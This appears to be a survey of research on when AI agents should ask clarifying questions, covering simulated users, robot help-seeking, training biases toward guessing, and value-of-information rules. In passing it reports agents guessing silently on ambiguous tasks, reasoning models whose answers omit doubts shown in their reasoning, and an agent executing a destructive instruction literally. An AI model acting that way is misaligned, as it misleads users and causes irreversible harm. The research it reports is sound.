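Two features of the test make the agents look worse than they might in practice. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the deadline. Some questions about twins were also reasonable when the agent asked them, even though the answers turned out not to matter. An agent that asks when vehicle 2 has to be back doesn't yet know that the answer is 10:40, and an earlier time might have changed the route.

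After a rejection, the agent could revise its plan up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models finished between 0.42 and 0.45, although their first plans had differed much more. Final plans are a poor measure of how well an agent asks questions, because it also learns from a rejection that something is wrong.

### How real people reply

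Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, always with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants could see the hidden facts and whether each plan would work. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they said or hinted that it was wrong without giving the fact that would correct it. A simulated operator with an ordinary prompt did this in 7% of such replies. People also wrote shorter messages, averaging 24 characters compared with 35.

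These differences had little effect on the final results. With people, 32.9% of first plans and 7.6% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 48.5% and 6.1% with the ordinary simulated operator. The simulation made the agent's task harder before the first plan and easier afterwards, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Similar final scores are therefore weak evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person.

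The 43% may not carry over to other settings. The participants were playing a role, and the rule that they answer only specific questions may have encouraged bare rejections. But a much larger study also found simulated users too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply details such as order numbers before the agent asked.

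Better models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study, some features became closer to theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. On a similar set of shopping tasks, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones.

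Simulated users also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. An agent that received a contradictory answer may have asked a good question but scored poorly because it acted on the reply.

A success rate with a simulated user therefore estimates how the agent does with that simulated user, and this applies to most results on coding agents too. Rankings of agents may not hold with people either, because an agent that submits a rough plan and waits for corrections will do well if the user always explains the mistake, and much worse if the user just says "that's wrong". Large differences under the same conditions are more reliable. DeepSeek's first plans were far more often infeasible when facts were missing, whether the replies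 came from people, the ordinary simulated operator, or a version that Tang and colleagues had adjusted to reply more like the participants. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

### Robots that ask for help

Robots also receive incomplete instructions. In *VagueBench* (2026), an agent washed a cabbage in the sink when the instruction named the sink, but failed to work out where to wash it when the instruction left that out. Mistakes can also be dangerous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire.

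KnowNo was an early attempt to give a robot a rule for asking that comes with a statistical guarantee. A language model proposes up to four next actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Because models are often overconfident, KnowNo doesn't rely on these probabilities directly. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if the set holds one action and asks a person to choose if it holds more.

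The method needs practice cases in which the right action is known. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right action these probabilities: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives error scores from 0.05 to 0.90. For N practice cases and an accepted failure rate ε, the method sorts the error scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With ε = 0.2, that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, where the error score is 0.65. Every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 then goes into the set. With ε = 0.1, the position is 9 and the minimum probability drops to 0.10.

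| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Something else | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Two actions: ask | Three actions: ask |
| "Place my lunch bowl in the microwave" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | One action: act | Two actions: ask |

The guarantee assumes that the new case is drawn from the same source as the nine practice cases. Its error score is then equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among theirs, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest practice score. When it is no larger, the right action is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but such a model will ask more often.

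The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the practice ones, the robot knows which objects are there and can carry out the action, and the person answers correctly. In a test with a kitchen robot and a target of 85%, KnowNo arrived at the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average over many situations, so a robot that meets an 85% target could still fail in every case with a metal bowl.

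KnowNo asked for help in 67% of the kitchen trials, compared with 81% for a simpler rule that added up the model's probabilities. Later work has tried to reduce how often robots ask. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small model with a penalty for giving wrong actions enough probability to join the right one in the set of candidate actions. In a simple grid world with six possible actions, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps with a 95% target, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, and did equally well.

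Other successors to KnowNo apply its idea to different parts of the robot's system. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction on a second model, which uses images to assess which of the robot's possible actions fits the task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting help by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, so it accounts for failed movements, which KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover.

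Researchers have paid less attention to whether people answer correctly, though even a question that would split the possibilities perfectly is of little use if the person is likely to get the answer wrong. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) presents a method that chooses questions partly by how easy they are to answer. When several similar objects are in view, the robot looks for a visible feature that both narrows the choice and is easy for a person to judge.

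## Why does training discourage questions?

Many of the models in these tests asked sensible questions when prompted to but otherwise guessed. The usual explanation is that they learned to guess during training because a question receives a lower score than an answer, whether people rate the replies or a program checks them.

### Rating one reply at a time

In preference training, a rater reads a conversation and compares several possible next replies from the model. A clarifying question is at a disadvantage because the rater judges it before anyone has answered it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer a complete answer that assumes one interpretation of the request over a question that leaves the task undone, but they didn't test human raters.

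Suppose a model's best guess at an ambiguous request suits 70% of raters, who give it 1, while the rest give it 0. All the raters give a clarifying question 0.4 when they first see it, because it is sensible but doesn't yet help them. Once the person has answered the question, the model's next reply is worth 0.9 to everyone, slightly less than a correct first answer because of the delay.

| What raters score | Guess | Question | Higher score |
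|---|---|---|---|
| The next reply only | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.4 | Guess |
| The finished exchange | 0.7 | 0.9 | Question |

When raters judge single replies, a clarifying question scores higher than a guess only if the guess suits fewer than 40% of them. That threshold rises to 90% when they judge the finished exchange. So if a guess would suit between 40% and 90% of raters, a model trained on ratings of single replies learns to guess, even though a question would serve people better.

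Showing raters the finished exchange may not be enough, because they usually say which reply they prefer without saying by how much. The 70% who got the right answer at once still prefer the guess, by 1 to 0.9, and outvote the 30% for whom it was useless. The standard reward model, known as Bradley-Terry, has the same problem. It assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is the reward for a reply. A 70% share of the votes gives the guess a lead of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, whether raters saw one turn or two. The question wins only if the developer averages scores across people.

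Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, express the argument about single replies as two objectives. Preference training looks for the behaviour that makes a single reply most useful on average, given the request and what the person wants. But the person benefits from the behaviour that makes the whole conversation most useful on average. Herlihy and colleagues add that the rater usually isn't the person who wrote the request. A rater who has to infer from a short request what the person wanted may not notice that the model inferred it too.

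They judged that more than 23% of 600 real chatbot requests lacked something critical, and GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly. This fits their account, but they studied only the finished model, so they couldn't tell which stage of training produced this behavior.

### Comparing models before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked at the stages separately. They took 100 emotional support chats, 100 English lessons and 100 conversations appealing for charity, and counted three acts by the supporter, teacher or persuader. A clarifying question checks something the other person has said, as when a teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement only signals understanding. For each turn by the supporter,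 teacher or persuader, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write a message in that person's place. They then used GPT-4 to classify the human and model messages.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the support chats, 3.05% of the human supporters' messages were clarifying questions, and none of GPT-3.5's were. The gap was smaller elsewhere. In the English lessons, 11.6% of the model's messages were follow-up questions, compared with 12.0% of the teachers'.

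A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments, so Shaikh and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model and the person made the same choice about whether to use an act, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a model that asks at random gets about 0.

They then tested two small open models on the support chats at different stages of training. In supervised training, a model imitates example replies. The preference stage used either DPO, which learns directly from pairs of replies, or PPO, which relies on a reward model.

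| Model and stage | Clarifying questions | Agreement (κ) | Follow-up questions | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | 0.48 | 27.87% | 0.36 |
| Llama 7B, before either stage | 3.01% | 0.14 | 15.59% | 0.18 |
| Llama 7B, supervised | 2.24% | 0.14 | 15.21% | 0.19 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 | 11.21% | 0.12 |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 | 12.12% | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 0.47% | 0.12 | 20.03% | 0.18 |
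| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 | 15.99% | 0.15 |

After preference training, follow-up questions were rarer in all three comparisons, and agreement with people was lower for both clarifying and follow-up questions. Shaikh and colleagues also saved ten copies of Mistral during its preference training. Agreement on clarifying questions tended to fall as training continued, with a correlation of −0.78. Supervised training did not have this effect.

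Shaikh and colleagues describe a decline in grounding acts with every algorithm they used, but clarifying questions became more frequent in two of the three comparisons. The largest fall, from 3.01% to 2.24%, came with supervised training. At rates this low, each figure represents a few dozen messages at most. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that preference training made clarifying questions rarer, though it is decent evidence that preference training worsened the timing of questions.

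UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train Mistral, favored replies without questions. In it, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. But these figures include every kind of question, even a closing offer of more help, and a language model rated the replies. Human raters might treat a well-chosen clarifying question differently.

### Do reward models mark questions down?

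A direct test would give a reward model a clarifying question and a silent guess for the same unclear request, then compare the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Diverging Preferences*, using language models that judge other models' replies. On underspecified requests, a judge scored clarifying questions 6.94 out of 10 on average and replies that covered several readings 8.48. They also examined the 50 WildBench benchmark requests that seemed most likely to divide opinion. For six of these, one model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's reply in five of those six cases.

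Six cases are very few, and the larger comparison didn't involve silent guesses. When a request has only two or three readings, covering them can also be the better response. The result still matters for training, because some developers use such judges in place of human raters.

The same study found that the outputs of judges and reward models hide disagreement among people. People disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and about a fifth of these disagreements involved an underspecified request. In the first dataset, a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). A judge can therefore rate a guess that suits 70% of people as highly as one that suits everybody.

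Zhang, Knox and Choi tested whether an ordinary reward model can recognise a useful question. They used Starling, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, to rank six candidate questions for each request. Training three small models on these rankings changed their final answer scores by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points. Training them instead on rankings based on whether each question led to the right answer raised the scores by 5 to 7 points. This supports the view that a question is hard to judge before it is answered, although Starling only ranked questions against each other, not against guesses.

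### Tests that reward lucky guesses

Automatic grading can penalize questions even more heavily. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading is part of the reason models state falsehoods confidently. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while holding back earns none, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero.

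Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading, including SWE-bench. The exception is WildBench, where a judge can give partial credit, but clarifying replies lost five times out of six there.

Training on checkable rewards uses a score of this kind as the reward. The guess from the earlier example, with its 70% chance of being right, would earn 0.7 on average. If nobody is there to reply, a question ends the attempt without a result, so it would earn 0 instead of the 0.4 it got from human raters. A lucky guess earns the full reward, just as it earns full marks on ordinary coding benchmarks.

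Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguous requests out of their formal definition of an error. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model assumes they mean mobile phones. But their argument about grading applies to ambiguous requests too, because it requires only that the model be unsure which answer the grader will accept.

Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

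p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). The 70% guess would then average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should hold back. This makes guessing less attractive, but a question still earns no more than "I don't know" unless the test includes someone who can answer it.

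### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models avoid giving a definite answer to questions that have none. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as abstaining, whether the model says that it doesn't know, points out what is missing or asks for it.

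Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. Their written reasoning often expressed doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which models show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but their answers don't mention it. When one of the two reasoning models was allowed to reason at greater length, it solved more problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics questions and less often on another.

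This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models. Tülu 3 provides better evidence, since its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised training and preference training mostly increased abstention, and training on checkable rewards then reduced it. However, abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this may be because the training examples included few such questions.

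The Tülu results count against the idea that preference training always favours a guess. But unlike a clarifying question, a statement that nobody knows the answer is a finished reply that a rater can judge immediately, so the argument about single replies could still hold for questions.

### Models that ask too much

Some recent models ask too often, which a simple bias against questions can't explain. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what a speaker was referring to. It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases where no question was needed and in 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of help, and it was right slightly less often (78.2%) than a version that never asked (79.2%).

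In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), the reasoning model K2-Think V2 fairly often found the right reading but took so many turns that its overall score was negative. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the ideal balance than GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. Yet GPT-4.1 almost never asked questions in Su and Cardie's tests, where the prompt told models to answer directly. How readily a model asks evidently depends a lot on the setting as well as on its training.

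*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models consulted an expert even when this was certain to lower their scores. When the prompt stated the expected score for each option, the seven models chose the better one 83% to 99.7% of the time. They could compare expected scores but didn't work out for themselves how many points they would lose by asking.

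Some developers also train models to ask questions. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when tasks are ambiguous. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4, without being pushed to ask, asked questions far more often on shortened bug reports than on full ones.

### Is the bias built into the method?

The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the training method but change what it rewards. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for refusing to answer a question that had an answer. With no penalty, the model refused far too often and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply, but adding a penalty reversed this.

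A reward can also push a model towards asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points when a model answers before it has gathered the missing information, but only 0.8 when it asks a question that addresses none of it.

Preference training responds to its ratings in the same way. When Zhang, Knox and Choi based the ratings on finished exchanges, with simulated users answering the model's questions, a Llama 2 model went from asking questions on 12% of requests to 56%. The bias towards guessing therefore comes from what developers choose to rate rather than from preference training itself.

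The bias against questions may still be hard to remove, because rating a single reply takes less work than rating a finished exchange. Someone has to answer the model's question before anyone can rate the exchange. Tasks with checkable results need a real or simulated user who knows what the request left out.

It is also unclear how much of commercial models' guessing is due to this, since their developers seldom publish the ratings they train on. Su and Cardie blame current rewards for the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, but they compared finished models and did not vary the reward.

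## When is a question worth asking?

A model that asked about everything would be tiresome to use, so developers who want training to reward good questions have to decide which questions are good. One standard, from decision theory, is to compare the burden of asking a question with how much the answer can be expected to improve the model's performance.

### A rule for two readings

Suppose a request has two readings, and the model gives the likelier one a probability of p. If it acts on that reading without asking, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong guess loses L compared with a right one. Its expected loss is therefore (1 − p) × L. If it asks and the user answers correctly, it loses only c, the cost of the question, which covers the user's time and any delay. Asking is better when

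c < (1 − p) × L

with c and L in the same units, such as minutes of the user's time. Take p = 0.8. If the model is about to delete files for good, and deleting the wrong ones would lose 50, it should ask if the question costs less than 0.2 × 50 = 10. If it is writing a draft that the user can easily change, a wrong guess might lose only 5, so it should ask only if the question costs less than 1.

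The rule also implies that a model should stop asking once its confidence reaches 1 − c ÷ L. When c = 2, that threshold is 96% for the deletion and 60% for the draft. If a model were instead told to ask whenever its confidence is below 90%, it would ask needlessly about the draft when it was 80% sure, and it would delete the files at 95% when it should have asked.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of deciding when to ask a question in guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In the guessing games, naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. Confidence thresholds could do well only after the researchers tuned them for each task and each penalty for asking. A method that calculated the expected gain from each question matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

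Their calculation extends the rule to any number of readings and actions. Let V(b) be the expected result of the best action given the model's current beliefs b, and let b_y be its beliefs after hearing the answer y. Then

value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

and the model asks if this exceeds c. Raiffa, Schlaifer and Howard developed this idea, the value of information, in the 1960s. A question has no such value if the model would do the same thing whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for one further benefit, because an answer can also give permission. An agent that knows exactly which logs the user means may still need her approval to delete them.

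### Wrong answers and unequal losses

The rule so far assumes that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the reply misleads the model with probability e, whichever reading is right. A model that follows the reply then has an expected loss of e × L, so the gain from asking falls to

(1 − p) × L − e × L = (1 − p − e) × L

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the question about the deletion is worth 5 instead of 10. It is worth nothing once e reaches 0.2, because the reply is then no more reliable than the model's own guess.

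This version assumes that both kinds of wrong guess lose the same amount. But suppose there is a 0.8 probability that "delete" means wipe the files and a 0.2 probability that it means archive them. Wiping files the user wanted archived loses 50, while archiving files she wanted wiped loses 5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 for wiping and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for archiving. The model's best guess is therefore to archive, although that is the less likely reading, and a question is worth at most 4.

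It also assumes that the user is equally likely to mislead the model under either reading. A user in a hurry may instead say yes to whatever the model proposes. If the model proposes the likelier reading, her reply is right 80% of the time, but it gives the model no information because she would have said yes whichever reading she meant.

A wrong guess also matters less when the user can correct it. If she can fix the result with one sentence, guessing first may take her no more effort than answering a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into a method called REVOIR, which simulates both asking first and acting first. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model. When the model's first answer was final, REVOIR asked between 1.9 and 5.6 questions per conversation,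 depending on how much text the user was willing to read and write. When the user could correct the answer, there were between 2 and 4 questions and corrections in total, with similar accuracy.

The simulated user knew which interpretation was right, but a real user may not notice when the model guesses without saying so, and a wrong guess that goes unnoticed causes the full loss. Even a user who notices the mistake cannot undo a permanent deletion.

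### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software designers applied this reasoning long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in the details, ask whether she wanted this, or do nothing. Horvitz gives each option one value if she wants the help and another if she doesn't, then picks the option with the highest expected value.

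For example, suppose that help the user wants is worth 1 and help she doesn't want is worth 0. Doing nothing is worth 1 if she didn't want help and 0.5 if she did, since she can still open the calendar herself. Asking leads to the right result, but the interruption subtracts 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9. If p is now the probability that she wants help, the expected values are p for acting, 1 − 0.5p for doing nothing and 0.9 for asking. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9. If she is busy and a question subtracts 0.3, LookOut should ask only when p is between 0.6 and 0.7. If a question subtracts more than one third, it should never ask.

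LookOut let users set these values or set the two thresholds directly. It also did less when its confidence was low. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it on those messages. The paper doesn't report whether the thresholds made the system more useful.

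### Choosing among questions

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked questions by expected value. In their example, a forum user wants help with settings in the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version she has is useful, because she can probably answer and the answer will probably help. The make of her wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether she runs a particular version on a particular type of processor is too specific, because a "no" would reveal very little.

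They score a question q about a post by considering each possible answer a:

value of q = Σ P(a given the post and q) × U(post with a added)

U measures how much more complete the answer would make the post. The formula doesn't subtract the post's current value, which doesn't affect the ranking but means the formula can't determine whether to ask at all.

Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both parts from about 77,000 forum posts, then had pairs of experts judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. For 27.7% of posts, the system's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar network that scored questions directly and 17.5% for random choice. The experts themselves seldom agreed on the best question (κ = 0.15). When Rao and Daumé removed the question actually asked on the forum from the candidates, the neural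 networks no longer differed significantly. The results therefore only weakly support ranking questions this way.

Another approach considers only how much uncertainty the answer should remove. Lindley proposed this measure, expected information gain, in 1956. It is the entropy of the model's beliefs before the answer minus the average entropy afterwards:

information gain = H(b) − Σ P(y) × H(b_y)

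Suppose the old logs are equally likely to be on any of four servers, two in London and two in Paris, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Asking for the city leaves two servers, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking "Is it the first London server?" identifies the server a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three servers (1.58 bits). The average remaining entropy is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

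The city question is better, but only if the model can ask again. After either question, the model has a 50% chance of picking the right server. A second yes-or-no question raises this to 100% if the first was about the city, and to 75% if it was about one server. Information gain is higher for the question that allows a more useful follow-up. A one-step calculation of value, like REVOIR's, can miss this advantage.

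But information gain doesn't measure what is at stake. The table shows two questions an agent might ask before deleting logs and writing a report on what it deleted.

| Question | Model's beliefs | Information gain | Loss if wrong | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The retired server or the live one?" | 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 50 | 5 |
| "Should the report list files by date or by size?" | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |

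The question about the report removes twice as much uncertainty as the question about the server, but if each question carries a penalty of 1, only the one about the server is worth asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain and one that asked questions until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4 mini, both versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar accuracy. REVOIR's advantage over simple prompting is less clear. With the small Llama model, it scored 0.544 out of 1 after an average of four questions, while an ordinary prompted agent scored 0.541 after 3.8.

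*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies expected value to agents that use tools. A tool has a fixed list of settings, which makes the possible readings of a request easier to count. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one Alex in her contacts has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask. Suppose an agent has to book one of four rooms for either one hour or two, and all eight possible bookings are equally likely. Learning the room raises the chance of a correct booking from 1/8 to 1/2, a gain of 3/8. Learning the length raises it to 1/4, a gain of 1/8, so the agent asks about the room first. The method subtracts a penalty from a question's gain if the agent has already asked about that setting, and the agent stops asking when the best remaining question would gain too little.

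On ambiguous requests, GPT-4o with this method made 59.7% of the necessary tool calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task, compared with 55.7% and 2.56 questions for the most accurate alternative. But it still asked an average of 1.08 questions on requests that weren't missing anything. The method also treats every error as equally bad (equivalent to always setting L to 1 in the two-reading rule), so choosing the wrong font counts as much as choosing the wrong bank account.

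### Before the work or during it

An agent that asks a question at the start has no work to undo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how fast answers lose value. They removed a fact from each task and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. The figures below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

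| Tasks and missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, data source | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

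In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, early answers helped more than late ones. In the tool-use tasks, most of the benefit of knowing the data source had gone by 30% of the way through the task, but in code repair even an answer at 90% was better than no answer. These results give weak support to the paper's conclusions that information about data sources keeps its value until about halfway, and that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row of results covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

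Late answers also waste work. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, up to 22% of the steps agents took before a late answer did not appear in runs with the full request. Some of those steps may have been useful exploration.

The agents in this experiment received the right fact without having to work out what to ask. A model has the least information about what is missing at the start, and HiL-Bench showed that many gaps become apparent only after it has read the files and documentation. A good time to ask is therefore often after the reading and before the first change that would be hard to undo.

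Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on the model's estimate of p, the probability that its guess is right, and that estimate is often too high. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether models could identify the item a description referred to. GPT-5 mini was 99% confident on average but right 91% of the time, and Qwen-72B was 91% confident but right 77% of the time. Suppose the penalty is 50 for a wrong guess and 2 for asking. If GPT-5 mini uses 99% for p, it will calculate that asking avoids an expected penalty of only 0.5, so it will guess. At its actual accuracy of 91%,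 asking avoids an expected penalty of 4.5, so it should ask.

Bad estimates can also lead a model to ask too many questions. With the largest penalty for asking that Dong and colleagues tried, their method scored −0.96 in the guessing games, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so it probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

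The loss from a mistake is even harder to estimate. In these experiments, the researchers chose the value of a correct answer, but users seldom say how bad a mistake would be. A rough judgment may be enough. If the model is 80% sure, it should ask whenever a mistake would do more than five times as much harm as asking, and wrongly deleting a company's records clearly would. But an agent that doesn't know about a legal duty to keep those records will underestimate the loss.

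Agents may also ignore foreseeable losses. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines five cases with ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. The models never mentioned the ambiguity, even when the action might be irreversible. Some happened to choose the safe reading, but in two cases the model carried out a destructive instruction literally.

The rule can't account for readings the model doesn't think of. If the model thinks of only one, p is 1 and a question seems worthless. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) found that models' first lists of possible meanings for database questions often left out valid ones. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026), models could work out 49% to 66% of the readings they had missed when asked about them directly. Even when a model could answer every reading separately, it gave all of them for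 only 12% to 28% of ambiguous questions.

A model can allow for this by reserving some probability for readings it hasn't thought of, as KnowNo did by adding "an option not listed here". If it reserves 5% and a wrong deletion loses 50, a question that would reveal the missing reading is worth up to 2.5. Asking "Debugging logs or access records?" might not reveal it, because the user may just pick one. Asking "Is there anything in this folder you need to keep?" is more likely to, provided she knows what the folder contains.

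## What does asking too often cost?

The rule for when to ask combines all the drawbacks of a question into one number, c. A question interrupts the user, who has to leave what she was doing, answer, and find her place again. It can also delay the work. If an agent stops to ask just after she goes home, an overnight job stalls until morning. Needless questions also reduce trust, and a user who has seen several may stop reading them. And if an agent asks "Delete these debugging logs?" twenty times and the answer is always yes, she may say yes the twenty-first time too, even though that folder also holds access records.

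An agent can reduce the first two problems by asking its questions in one message and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answers. Lost trust and careless replies are harder to limit, because a needless question makes later, necessary ones less useful.

### What each question gains

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list interruption, delay and lost trust as the costs of asking. They don't measure any of these, but they do measure how much agents gain from each question. Their method starts with complete tasks and removes details. A language model picks out the details in a task and gives each two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task fails if the agent gets the detail wrong, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover it. Then

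priority for removal = criticality × (1 − guessability)

One task asks for a payroll file with a particular name, made from a particular attendance file. Getting either name wrong ruins the result, so both have a criticality of 1. The agent can't work out the output name from the folders, so its guessability is 0 and its priority is 1. The agent could find the attendance file by listing the folder, so that name's guessability and priority are both 0.5.

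The model can delete a detail or make it vague, for example by replacing a colour code with "a specific shade of blue". In a trial on office tasks, an agent succeeded on 30% of tasks with deleted details and 19% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to guess confidently when the wording is vague, whereas a deletion can make it obvious that something is missing. The final benchmark only deletes details, one or two per task.

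Agents then attempt each altered task several times, and the results decide its class.

| Class | Result of the attempts | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | All failed | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one succeeded, but they ended in different states | 94 |
| Benign | All ended in the same successful state | 70 |

If every attempt fails in the same way, a second model checks whether the deletion has created a different but complete task. Pu and colleagues discard such cases because they leave nothing to ask about. A deletion could turn "Find all users aged 18 to 34" into "Find all users", for example.

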